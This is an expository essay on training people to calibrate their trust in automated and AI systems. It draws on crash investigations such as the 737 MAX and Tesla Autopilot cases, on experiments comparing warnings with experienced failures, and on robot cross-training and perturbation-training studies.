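In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation in which it had reviewed 956 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and controls, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether those changes were adequate.

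Other manufacturers' systems have limits that are just as hard for drivers to notice. In January 2025, NHTSA stepped up an investigation of Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system after two fatal collisions in 2024 with cars stopped on motorways at night. It reported that at 62 miles per hour or more, the software was designed not to respond to some stationary objects far ahead, because doing so could cause needless braking. A driver who had only seen the car slow down smoothly behind moving traffic would have had no reason to suspect this. In October 2025, NHTSA also began investigating traffic violations by Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, including whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene.

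### Which failures could training have prevented?

Training might have prevented an accident if an operator who knew all about the limit would have had the information, time and means to act on it. Otherwise, someone had to change the machine or the way people used it. Most of these accidents involved both kinds of failure.

| Accident | What training could have improved | What needed a redesign |
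|---|---|---|
| Patriot | The director's grasp of what "ready" would do, and crews' willingness to question a target | An automatic mode that gave crews few points at which to intervene |
| Air France 447 | Manual flying at high altitude without reliable airspeed | Probes that iced up, and confusing warnings |
| Lion Air 610 | Knowledge of MCAS, use of checklists, and the handover between pilots | Dependence on one sensor, repeated activation, and the missing alert |
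| Ethiopian 302 | Fully correcting the tail surface before turning off its motor | The same dependence on one sensor and repeated activation |
| Mountain View | Little, since the driver had already seen the fault | Weak monitoring of attention, and use in conditions the system could not handle |

Air France 447 is the strongest case for training. The aircraft could still fly normally after it lost its airspeed readings, and a crew that had practised the situation would have known to hold attitude and engine power steady. In the Patriot case, training could have corrected the misunderstanding about the launchers, but Hawley doubted that any crew could stay alert enough for the job. A general had described the job to his organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 35 years with the system, Hawley no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant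 for someone supervising it.

### Does blaming training excuse bad design?

Critics object that calls for better training let manufacturers off too easily. A manufacturer can build a machine that fails dangerously, assume a competent operator will prevent an accident, and then blame the operator who does not. Updating a manual is also much cheaper than redesigning an aircraft. The pattern also appears outside aviation. After the destroyer USS John McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), which links this accident and the Patriot shootdowns to the way the military develops software.

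The 737 MAX crashes support much of this objection. A single faulty sensor could make MCAS activate repeatedly, and Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and correct the problem. After the first crash, the FAA's immediate remedy was better instructions, but a second aircraft crashed four months later even though its crew had used the recommended switches. Boeing eventually changed the software, which protects even crews who have never heard of MCAS. Boeing said the new version would work only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could overcome with the control column.

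Defenders of training can reply that the pilots' performance still mattered. KNKT found that Lion Air's first officer could not perform the first steps of the airspeed checklist from memory and took a long time to find the checklist. His instructors had recorded similar difficulties, and the airline's extra briefings had not fixed them. The captain, however, kept the same aircraft under control until he handed it over. Redesign also takes time, and until it is finished, people have to operate the machine they have.

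Both arguments have merit, but the objection is stronger in this case. Better training might have saved Lion Air 610, but one faulty sensor and a few hurried decisions could still have turned a routine flight into a crash. The NTSB noted that experts broadly agree that aircraft should be designed to limit the consequences of human error. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman also stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

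The objection does not show that training is unimportant. Leaving MCAS out of the manual was a training failure, for which the manufacturer and the regulator were responsible. The wish to avoid simulator training had also influenced the design from the start. Boeing used MCAS to make the new aircraft feel like the old one but did not tell pilots about it.

### What accidents cannot show

The Lion Air flights disproved the assumption that pilots always recognise an MCAS fault within seconds. But we cannot estimate from them how often crews would fail to recognise it, or how much a particular course would help, because investigators mainly study flights that ended badly.

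Suppose that 100 operators fly drones into smoke, and only 10 of them have had training on it. If a tenth of each group miss a casualty, untrained operators will account for nine of the ten failures. An investigator who looked only at the failures might blame the lack of training. The investigator would also have to count the 90 operators who coped to see that the trained operators did no better.

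Records of successful recoveries are rarer, but KNKT obtained some. Boeing knew of 30 flights on its aircraft between 2001 and 2018 in which the stall warning had shaken the control column. The crew turned back on 21 flights, diverted on three and continued to their destination on five, and their decision on the remaining flight was unknown. Faulty angle sensors had caused most of the cases on 737s. Only one of the 30 flights was on a 737 MAX, the flight before the Lion Air crash. Crews of other models had therefore managed similar false warnings, which suggests that MCAS made the fault much more dangerous. But the list did not include the crashes, and nobody had recorded how well each crew was trained.

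Even two flights with the same fault are hard to compare. The Lion Air crew that landed safely had an extra pilot in the cockpit, who noticed that the aircraft was diving, and an engineer had told the captain that the sensor had been replaced. The crew that crashed had neither advantage, as far as the recordings show, and air traffic controllers gave them eight changes of heading while they struggled. Any of these differences, or the pilots' skill, could explain the different outcomes.

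Investigators also know the outcome when they judge what operators should have done. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director because, in its view, he had enough information to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, since the crew probably did not know that they were firing at an aircraft. The same bias can affect an investigator's judgement that training would have helped, because the fault is obvious after months spent reconstructing it. A fairer test of training would give trained and untrained operators the same fault without warning, and count both recoveries and failures.

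## Is it enough to tell operators about weaknesses, or must they see failures?

A warning is the cheapest form of calibration training, since a paragraph in a manual costs much less than an hour in a simulator. To test whether a warning is enough, experimenters can warn all the operators, show only some of them a failure, and later give everyone the same unannounced fault.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), did this with 24 engineering students who looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid's work against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but they had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds.

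The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, half of them saw it handle ten faults perfectly. The other half saw it miss two of the ten, with feedback so that nobody overlooked the misses. In the test, the aid got nine faults right and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had also seen misses in practice.

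The students who had seen misses also called up more readings when there was no alarm, about 19 a minute against 14. But by the aid's second miss the two groups were nearly the same, at 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what they had not learned from the warning. That failure did no harm on a simulated spacecraft, but a drone operator who learns the same lesson on the job may already have left someone in a smoky room.

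At the end of the test, the aid correctly raised an alarm but named the wrong fault. About three-quarters of the students followed its advice, and those who had seen missed alarms did no better than the rest. By contrast, in an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, people who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the spacecraft more closely when it raised no alarm.

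People therefore seem to learn to doubt only the function they have seen fail. This is reasonable, since the other functions may work well, but a course then has to show each important kind of failure. Watching the drone miss a casualty in smoke, for example, may not make an operator doubt the position it reports.

People do become better at catching wrong diagnoses when they have already experienced a failure of the same kind. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave 88 students a similar task and again warned all of them. Half met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and everybody met one at the end. Two of the 44 students with the earlier experience followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without it. Six of these 11 students had not checked every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them apparently did not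 fully take in what they saw.

In both experiments, the students faced the critical failure on the same day as the earlier failure. A later experiment with 45 people left a week between training and test. People who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very likely to make a mistake when it misdiagnosed one, which again suggests that they had learned about only one kind of failure.

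*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on why people check automated systems too little, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following wrong automated advice or overlooking what the automation misses, and that experts make these errors too. The spacecraft experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". A practice failure that cuts such errors from 20% to under 5% is still well worth the time.

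### Informed drivers who still crashed

The students had time to check the aid's advice, but a driver may have only a few seconds. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers follow another vehicle on a test track in a car that steered itself and kept its distance. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. In two of the three experiments, with 76 drivers, the test car did not brake for the obstacle. These drivers had read or heard that the car had limits and that they might have to intervene, and reminders kept their attention on the road. Even so, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

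More detailed instruction made little visible difference. Five of the 16 drivers who had read a two-page manual crashed. So did 16 of the other 60, who had attended a presentation about a week earlier where they were told that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Most of the drivers who crashed after reading the manual said they had trusted the car to act.

The drivers with the manual had even seen a failure. Fifteen minutes into the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not intervene. The car then steered back by itself, so drivers who waited may have concluded that it corrects its own mistakes. A demonstration can mislead trainees in this way if they never see what would have happened without the correction.

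These experiments cannot show whether the instructions helped, because the drivers with minimal instructions were in a car that did brake. The drivers were also Volvo employees on a closed track, and some who hit the bag said a crash in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous.

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for NHTSA, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) gave 96 drivers training that set high or low expectations of a steering system. Whichever training they received, some drivers then drove a more capable version and others a less capable one. Midway through the test-track session, the car left its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that had been out of sight.

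The training made no measurable difference to how quickly drivers responded. It affected their habits, because those who expected more of the system took their hands off the wheel more often, whichever version they had. After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more. However, every driver experienced a surprise, so there was no comparison group to show how drivers would have changed without one.

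### From noticing a failure to dealing with it

An operator who notices a failure still has to deal with it, often with other people's help. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared calibration training with coordination training in 30 teams that used a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer. The third member, the pilot, was a researcher in another room following a script, but the participants believed the pilot was a computer program.

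The three communicated by text. The navigator told the pilot where the next target was and the speed and altitude limits there. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good. A session lasted about seven hours and included half an hour of slides, a 40-minute practice mission and five more missions of the same length. The first of the five ran normally, and each of the others contained two failures.

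Some failures were the agent's own. The pilot failed to understand messages and kept asking for the same information, or it flew at the wrong speed and height for the target. In the last mission, a simulated attacker hijacked the drone, and the pilot reported that the drone was on course while it flew towards an enemy position. Other failures affected the equipment. The photographer or the pilot lost the flight data, the photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot, or all the screens went dark one after another. The researchers left one mixed failure out of the analysis.

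Ten teams received each type of training. Control teams learned their jobs and flew the practice mission. For coordination training, the slides also encouraged participants to share essential information, and the pilot demonstrated this in the practice mission by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60. For calibration training, the slides described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and told participants they would need to be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher prompted participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

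Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the agent's failures, but neither prediction held. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Coordination training compared with control | Calibration training compared with control |
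|---|---|---|
| Agent failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No significant improvement |
| Equipment failures overcome | No significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.853) | No significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.853) |
| Speed and success in photographing targets | Better (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.173) |
| Messages giving information, per request for it | More (p = 0.030) | No significant difference (p = 0.517) |
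| Final agreement with "I trusted the pilot" | No significant difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Coordination training may have helped with the agent's failures because a confused pilot needed the right information promptly and repeatedly, and these teams had learned to send information early. They kept doing so after practice, even though the pilot returned to its slower script. Equipment failures required different responses, such as relaying a message through the navigator, but the training had rehearsed only the normal exchange of information. Perturbation training would have added disruptions.

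The trust result is harder to interpret. Participants rated their trust in the pilot after the first and last missions. Ratings stayed about the same in teams with calibration training and ended higher than in the other two groups. But scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence showed no significant difference.

Steady trust may also be poorly calibrated, because the pilot began to fail only after the first rating. Participants with calibration training may have expected the failures and had no reason to change their minds, or the warning may have made them too forgiving. Asking them to predict when the pilot would fail could have helped distinguish these explanations.

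The experiment was a poor test of whether calibrated trust improves decisions, because only the pilot could fly the drone. Participants who distrusted it could keep trying or give up, but unlike the warehouse operator, they could not take over. Teams with calibration training had also seen little more than a slow reply, which only loosely resembled the failures they faced later. This did little to prepare them, as one would expect from the spacecraft results.

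With ten teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. If they had halved the usual threshold to 0.025 because they tested two types of failure, the overall difference between groups on the agent's failures (p = 0.036) would not have been significant. They had not predicted that difference, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a course on it. The scripted pilot also never learned from its teammates, whereas some real agents would.

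### Choosing which failures to show

Trainees have time to study only a limited number of cases. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) used an algorithm to choose them. They assumed that people who have studied an example will treat similar cases the same way. Under that assumption, the algorithm can predict how a set of examples would change a person's decisions about when to rely on an AI, and search for a small set that improves those decisions as much as possible.

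For the search drone, an engineer could start with records of 100 rooms that contain the drone's report, an operator's own judgement from the raw video, and the truth. With the accuracy figures used earlier, the results would look like this:

| | Drone's mistakes | Operator's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 clear rooms | 4 | 20 |
| 20 smoky rooms | 9 | 5 |

An operator who always relies on the drone makes 13 mistakes. If an example from a smoky room persuades her to take over in smoke, she makes nine, so the algorithm should choose that example early. Showing her one of the drone's four mistakes in clear air could do harm, because she might start taking over in clear rooms, where she makes five times as many mistakes as the drone. A real failure can therefore be a bad teaching example if it is not typical of the conditions where it happened.

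The trainee works through the chosen cases and, with help, draws a general lesson from each. In a 2023 extension, Mozannar and other colleagues had a language model describe the regions where people should rely more or less on the AI. For the drone, a description might be "rooms with thick smoke". An instructor can then test the trainee on new cases from the same region to see whether she has understood the rule or only remembers the example.

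Mozannar and colleagues tried the 2022 method with online workers who answered questions that required several steps of reasoning. Performance improved when workers drew the right lessons from the examples, but those workers may also have been more careful or capable to begin with. The method depends on records of past cases, so it cannot select examples of a failure that nobody has recorded.

### Does it help to explain how the system works?

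A written description can cover more situations than a handful of examples. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading with practice. Sixty people, most of them experienced gamers, each flew an aircraft in a computer game alongside one flown by software. They had four minutes a round to identify targets and the weapons carried by hostile ones. Identifying the weapons meant flying within their range, and the software's aircraft was better suited to this because it withstood damage better.

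Twenty people read a six-page document on the software's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 flew a practice round with it, and a control group of 20 learned little more than how to give it commands. Both prepared groups sent the software's aircraft to identify weapons more often than the control group did, especially in the first two rounds. The control group began to adopt the same strategy later. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for the practice group and 1,275 for the control group.

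Reading and practice led to different habits. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the software. This protected their own aircraft, but they missed the bonus for finishing early because the software could not identify every weapon in time by itself. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let the software set its own priorities, but they had a weaker grasp of how it chose targets and found the task more frustrating.

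Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination. The practice group also had one more round with the software than the readers did. The study concerned the software's ordinary strengths and limits, so it does not show how either group would have coped with a malfunction.

Explaining how a system works may even make people less careful. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a job application letter with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. Beforehand, half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced suggestions. The researchers set the assistant to include a language mistake in two of every five suggestions.

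People who had watched the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked, but per word written, they accepted more faulty suggestions and their letters needed more corrections. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. The longer video explained how the assistant worked but not where it was likely to fail, so the result is not evidence against explicit warnings. Most participants noticed mistakes while writing, yet some mistakes still reached the finished letters.

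This result may not hold up either. The pilot study of eight people found the opposite pattern, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions accepted after the shorter explanation and 11% of those accepted after the longer one. In the main study, two-thirds of the people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the others, although the researchers found no sign that this explained the faulty suggestions people accepted. The assistant also used a version of GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. Current assistants rarely make spelling mistakes, and their errors of fact or judgement may be much harder to spot.

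### Can seeing failures make people rely too little?

Trainees who are shown a system's failures may stop relying on it even where it works well. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students' trust dropped sharply after the aid gave a wrong diagnosis early on. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but it stayed below that of students who saw no failure until the end.

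Seeing the early failure had a small effect on the students' behaviour. Those who had seen it checked 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. But the number of checks does not show how often students rejected good advice.

Lower trust may not last, and people can become more careful without losing trust. In the experiment that left a week between training and test, the differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test. The drivers studied by Russell and colleagues paid more attention after their surprise, but their stated trust did not change significantly. In the drone study by Johnson and colleagues, teams with coordination training ended with less trust in the pilot than teams with calibration training, but overcame more of its failures than the control teams.

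Written information can make people overcautious too. In the game used by Bowers and colleagues, readers steered the software's aircraft by hand more than the other groups and used its automatic mode less. Several people in the reading and control groups said they avoided this mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once the scored rounds had begun. Those who had practised with the software had already been able to try the mode without risk.

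Still, some people respond to errors by relying on a system too little, as the participants with only basic French did in Han and colleagues' speech-translation test. The drone operator's training should therefore include clear rooms and light haze, where she can see that the drone performs better than she does.

Training also makes rare failures look common, because instructors add failures to sessions that might otherwise contain none. Suppose the drone loses its way once in 500 flights, but twice in ten practice flights. The trainee will learn to recognise the failure, but she may also expect it far too often. The instructor has to tell her how rare the failure is as well as show it to her.

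## Does practising together make a better team?

The spacecraft aid, the test cars and the scripted drone pilot did not change as people got to know them, so only the people could learn. In joint practice, the machine's software can also change between rounds. Robotics researchers have tried this mainly with cross-training and perturbation training, two methods already used to train human teams.

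### Swapping roles with a robot

In *Human-robot cross-training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) had people do a small assembly job with an industrial robot. The person put screws into three positions, and the robot drilled each one. Even in this simple task, people preferred different sequences. Some liked to place all the screws before any drilling began, while others wanted the robot to drill each screw before they placed the next.

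The robot's software represented the job as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices step by step when the results are uncertain. The model lists the possible states of the workbench, such as one screw in place and none drilled, and the actions the robot can take. It also contains transition probabilities, which describe what the person is likely to do next given the state and the robot's action, and rewards, which describe how desirable each robot action is in each state. The software uses these numbers to work out a policy, which specifies the action with the highest expected total reward in each state.

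The person and the robot practised in a virtual workshop, in rounds of two phases. In the forward phase, the person placed screws and the robot drilled, as in the real job. The software counted what the person did in each state and updated the transition probabilities. In the rotation phase, they swapped roles. The software added a fixed bonus to the reward for each drilling action the person chose, then computed a new policy.

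Suppose the robot starts by waiting until all three screws are in place, but the person wants it to drill each one immediately. When they swap roles, the person drills the first screw as soon as the robot has placed it. The bonus makes "drill now" more valuable in that state. If the bonus is large enough compared with the starting rewards, the robot will drill at once in the next round.

The person can also learn from the swap. While the person drills, the robot places screws, choosing what to do at random according to the probabilities it has estimated for the person's actions. It therefore imitates the person's habits as the software has recorded them. Someone who works from right to left might see the robot work from left to right and realise that the record is wrong.

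A drone operator could swap only some of her tasks with the drone. She could fly the search route while its software chose the next room, but the drone could not take over her radio and lead the rescuers.

### Measuring the robot's uncertainty

Nikolaidis and Shah tracked the robot's learning with the entropy rate, which measures how uncertain the software is about the person's next action:

H = −Σ μ(s) Σ p(s′|s) log₂ p(s′|s)

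Here μ(s) is the share of time the team spends in state s, and p(s′|s) is the probability that the person's next action leads to state s′. The calculation assumes that the robot acts as the person prefers.

For example, in one state the person might either place another screw or wait. The software starts with one imaginary observation of each action, so both have a probability of 50% and the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. After the person places a screw three times in a row, the software has four observations of placing and one of waiting, so the probabilities are 80% and 20% and the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the team spends half its time in this state and half in one where the person has only one possible action, the entropy rate falls from 0.5 to 0.36 bits, a 28% drop.

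A low figure means the software is confident, but it may still be wrong. A robot that gave a 99% probability to the wrong action would have an entropy of only 0.08 bits. If a few unexpected events lowered that probability to 50%, its model would be better, but its entropy would rise to 1 bit. The measure is therefore most useful alongside a check of what the person does.

A rise in the robot's uncertainty can also be informative. Among people who cross-trained, this uncertainty differed significantly after the last round between those who had kept their preferred way of working and those who had changed it. Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues therefore discussed using the measure to detect human errors during the work (*Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, 2015). A drone's software might similarly detect that an operator who had always answered within seconds has begun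 to answer erratically, although it could not identify the cause.

### Does swapping roles work better than giving feedback?

In the 2013 experiment, Nikolaidis and Shah asked 36 people recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) how they wanted to do the job, then started the robot with a policy clearly different from each person's preference. One group swapped roles with the robot. The other group always placed the screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, and a standard learning algorithm used the ratings to adjust the robot's behaviour. Everyone then did the job with the real robot, named Abbie.

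| Result | Swapped roles | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's drilling actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Agreement with "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds |

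All five differences were statistically significant. The times come only from the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one, because other preferences involve different amounts of waiting. Nikolaidis and Shah reported a 41% cut in the person's waiting time, but their averages give 29%. They did not compare how long the whole job took. Cross-training took slightly longer than rating, by an amount they could not measure reliably.

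Among the 28 people whose preferences stayed the same, the robot's uncertainty fell further in the cross-training group (p = 0.04). In *Human-Robot Interactive Planning using Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2012) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment in a purely virtual setting (p = 0.02).

These results show that the robot learned people's preferences better, but not that swapping roles was the reason. A person who drills a screw shows the robot the right action, while a person who rates the robot only tells it whether the action it tried was good. The experiment had no group that demonstrated the drilling without swapping roles, for example by recording it alone, and such a group might have done just as well.

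It is even less clear what the people learned. The researchers measured similarity by asking participants what they wanted the robot to do and comparing the answers with its policy. A robot that copied each person's preferences would score 100%, even if the person had learned nothing about it. Eight people changed their preferences during the experiment, but the researchers did not test whether the change helped them.

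The partners also only needed to agree on a drilling order, since any order works if both follow it. Nobody had to learn whether the robot drilled badly in some positions, as a drone operator might have to learn that a drone fails in smoke.

### Practising with disturbances

Swapping roles becomes impractical when a team is large or its roles are very different. Perturbation training avoids this problem because members keep their own roles while the conditions change.

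*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared perturbation training with two other methods in 26 human teams that controlled a simulated drone. Some teams cross-trained. Others repeated a standard procedure until they knew it well (procedural training). The perturbation teams had to coordinate in new ways because the researchers restricted how they could interact. Each team flew nine missions, three of which tested how it coped with new situations.

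The perturbation teams did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. The cross-trained teams had the highest average in the third and gained the most knowledge of teamwork, while the procedural teams adapted worst. ASU News' *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition* reports that Cooke found the results somewhat surprising, since cross-training was so common that many people assumed it was the best way to make a team adaptable.

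Gorman and colleagues think perturbation training works because the variety in training matches the variety a team needs later. Suppose an operator always learns about blocked corridors from the same firefighter. If the firefighter's radio fails during training, she has to find out who else knows. Cross-training might teach her what each firefighter does without ever making her get the information another way. The coordination training that Johnson and colleagues tested had the same gap.

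Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2007) reported similar results in an earlier conference paper, *Knowledge training versus process training*. They reported that perturbation training led to better performance under a high workload, and that rigid practice led to worse performance in one of the missions flown weeks later. This study is not an independent replication, because it came from the same research group and used the same kinds of training and a similar simulator.

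Long practice together can make a team less flexible. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010) describes an experiment in which teams without a long shared history adapted better to roadblocks than teams that had stayed together. A crew that always trains with the same drone might similarly settle into habits that fail when conditions change.

However, where departing from the standard procedure could be dangerous, instructors often want everyone to perform it in exactly the same way. The National Academies committee listed the choice between varied and standardised practice for human-AI teams as an open research question.

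### A robot that keeps its old strategies

People who practise under changed conditions can remember what worked before, but a simple learning algorithm may overwrite what it learned earlier. *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* (Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah, 2017) introduces an algorithm called AdaPT (Adaptive Perturbation Training), which keeps a separate strategy for each variant of a task and adapts them all when a new variant appears.

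The task required a person and a robot to put out fires in five neighbouring houses. Each fire had an intensity from 0 (out) to 4 (house destroyed), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. In one turn, partners who attacked the same fire lowered its intensity by 2.9 levels on average, while partners on separate fires removed 1.1 levels each. Working together was therefore better against a large fire but wasteful against a small one. The best plan also depended on wind, which could spread fires to neighbouring houses, and on dry conditions, which could make a large fire destroy its house on the next turn.

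The robot stored each strategy as a table of Q-values, with one value for each combination of state, human action and robot action. A Q-value is an estimate of the total reward the team will get if it takes those actions in that state and chooses well afterwards. All the rewards in this task were penalties, so values closer to zero were better.

After each turn, the software moves the value 5% of the way towards the latest evidence. Suppose a pair of actions has a value of −100. The team tries it, loses 30 points and reaches a state whose best value is −50. The latest evidence is −80 (−30 plus −50), so the value rises from −100 to −99.

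When the team meets a new combination of wind and dryness, AdaPT runs many simulated attempts in a fraction of a second:

1. It picks one of the stored tables. At first every table has the same chance.
2. It plays through the task with that table, choosing actions for both the robot and a simulated person and occasionally trying a random pair.
3. It uses what happened to update all the tables, including those it did not pick.
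4. It updates the average reward of the table it picked.
5. It makes high-scoring tables slightly more likely to be picked next time, then repeats the process.

The robot picks a table with probability proportional to e^(τW), where W is the table's average reward and τ starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 after each attempt. After 50 attempts, τ is 0.5. If a table from windy practice then averages −60 and one from dry practice averages −66, the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the windy table. At the end, the robot uses the table with the best average.

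AdaPT is based on an older algorithm that uses past strategies only as guides while it fills in a new table. AdaPT instead starts from tables that already contain useful values, so it needs fewer attempts. In the researchers' computer tests, it did better than the older algorithm on most versions of the fire task.

In the real exercise, the person and the robot took turns taking the initiative, an arrangement called mixed initiative. On its turn, the robot could suggest actions for both partners or just announce its own. It made a suggestion only when the best joint plan was clearly better than the expected result if the person chose freely. It also rejected the person's suggestion if it had a much better action available.

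### Did the person's practice matter?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method with 36 people, each of whom did six practice rounds with a simulated robot. One group practised for two rounds in each of three conditions (calm, windy and dry) with a robot that used AdaPT. A second group had the same practice, but its robot used ordinary Q-learning and kept updating a single table. A third group practised only in calm conditions, also with ordinary Q-learning. All three groups then took three new tests, with ten seconds to agree on each move.

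| Test | AdaPT compared with the same practice and ordinary learning | AdaPT compared with repeated practice in calm conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No wind or dryness | Better (p = 0.0037) | No significant difference |
| Light wind, very dry | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.0045) |
| Strong wind, slightly dry | Better (p = 0.0491) | Higher average, but not significant |

AdaPT did not significantly beat both alternatives on any single test. The pattern still makes sense, because the last practice session was dry. A robot with a single table was therefore well prepared for the very dry test but had partly lost what it had learned in calm conditions. In calm conditions, the AdaPT teams performed about as well as teams that had practised only in those conditions.

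The people in both robot groups had the same practice, so comparing those groups shows that people could not make up for a poor learning algorithm. The comparison with repeated practice is harder to interpret because both the variety of the practice and the algorithm changed. The study had no fourth group in which people practised only in calm conditions but then worked with a robot that had prepared for wind and dryness by itself. If such a group had done as well, the people's varied practice would have added nothing.

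This is a real possibility, because most of the robot's practice did not involve the person. It ran 200,000 simulated attempts before each round, while the person filled in questionnaires between rounds. The researchers also ran a simulation in which software played the human partner. When the robot controlled most decisions, a partner who chose actions at random did better than a perfectly rational one on five of ten tasks and worse on the other five. In such a team, the score is almost no guide to what the human partner has learned. When the partner had more control, the rational one did at least as well as the random one on eight of the ten tasks.

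Participants seemed to notice a difference. Compared with those who had practised in calm conditions, those in the AdaPT group agreed more strongly that their team adapted well (p = 0.002) and that the robot made useful suggestions (p = 0.02), though both answers could reflect a better robot.

Another 12 people practised in simulation with AdaPT and then took the tests with a PR2, a two-armed research robot that spoke to them. On average, they scored slightly higher than the people who stayed in simulation, but the difference was not significant. Practice on a screen may therefore be enough to learn a joint plan. However, the physical version was easy, with lights under cups as fires, buttons to put them out, and an experimenter who corrected speech recognition errors.

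### Better understanding without better results

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have studied the person's learning more directly. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) use "co-learning" for the process in which people and AI adapt to each other and learn together over time. They distinguish planned learning from learning that happens in the course of the work.

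To plan it, they wrote what they call learning design patterns. Each pattern specifies a situation and what one partner should then do to help the other learn. For example, if a team member lacks the knowledge to do a task, the pattern might have that member explain what they are doing so that the others can see what is missing. For the drone team, a pattern might have the drone stop at the edge of a smoky corridor and report what its camera can still detect, and then have the operator say what she would do.

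Participants worked with a robot to find victims in a simulated earthquake area and take them to a command post. The researchers deliberately left gaps in what each partner knew and designed some tasks to be easier with the other's help, or impossible without it. Participants who had the patterns to help them gained more knowledge and understood the robot better than those who did not, but their teams did not perform better.

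A 2022 study by the same group had found the same gap between understanding and performance. The researchers thought this was because people were treating the robot as a tool and did not realise that learning about it would help the team. They revised the exercise accordingly, and participants in the 2025 study interacted with the robot more, liked it more and showed more commitment. But the gap remained, which counts against the idea that people's attitudes were the main obstacle.

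One plausible explanation is that what people learned did not improve their decisions, just as knowing that a drone has trouble with smoke does not help an operator who sees no better herself. The learning activities may also take time and attention from the mission, in which case the benefit would appear only later. A short experiment cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

Despite the name, the 2025 study tested only how people learned. Van den Bosch and colleagues called it a first step and planned to include the AI's learning later.

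### Practising with a stand-in for a teammate

Joint practice is also hard to schedule because everyone has to be free at the same time. Firefighters on different shifts may rarely be able to train with the drone operator. Software could take the place of the missing people, much as a hidden person can take the place of an unfinished machine.

Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, tested this with a cooperative restaurant game. The waiter recommended dishes and knew what customers liked, while the chef knew which ingredients were left. Neither could see the other's information, so a good waiter had to learn how a particular chef tended to respond.

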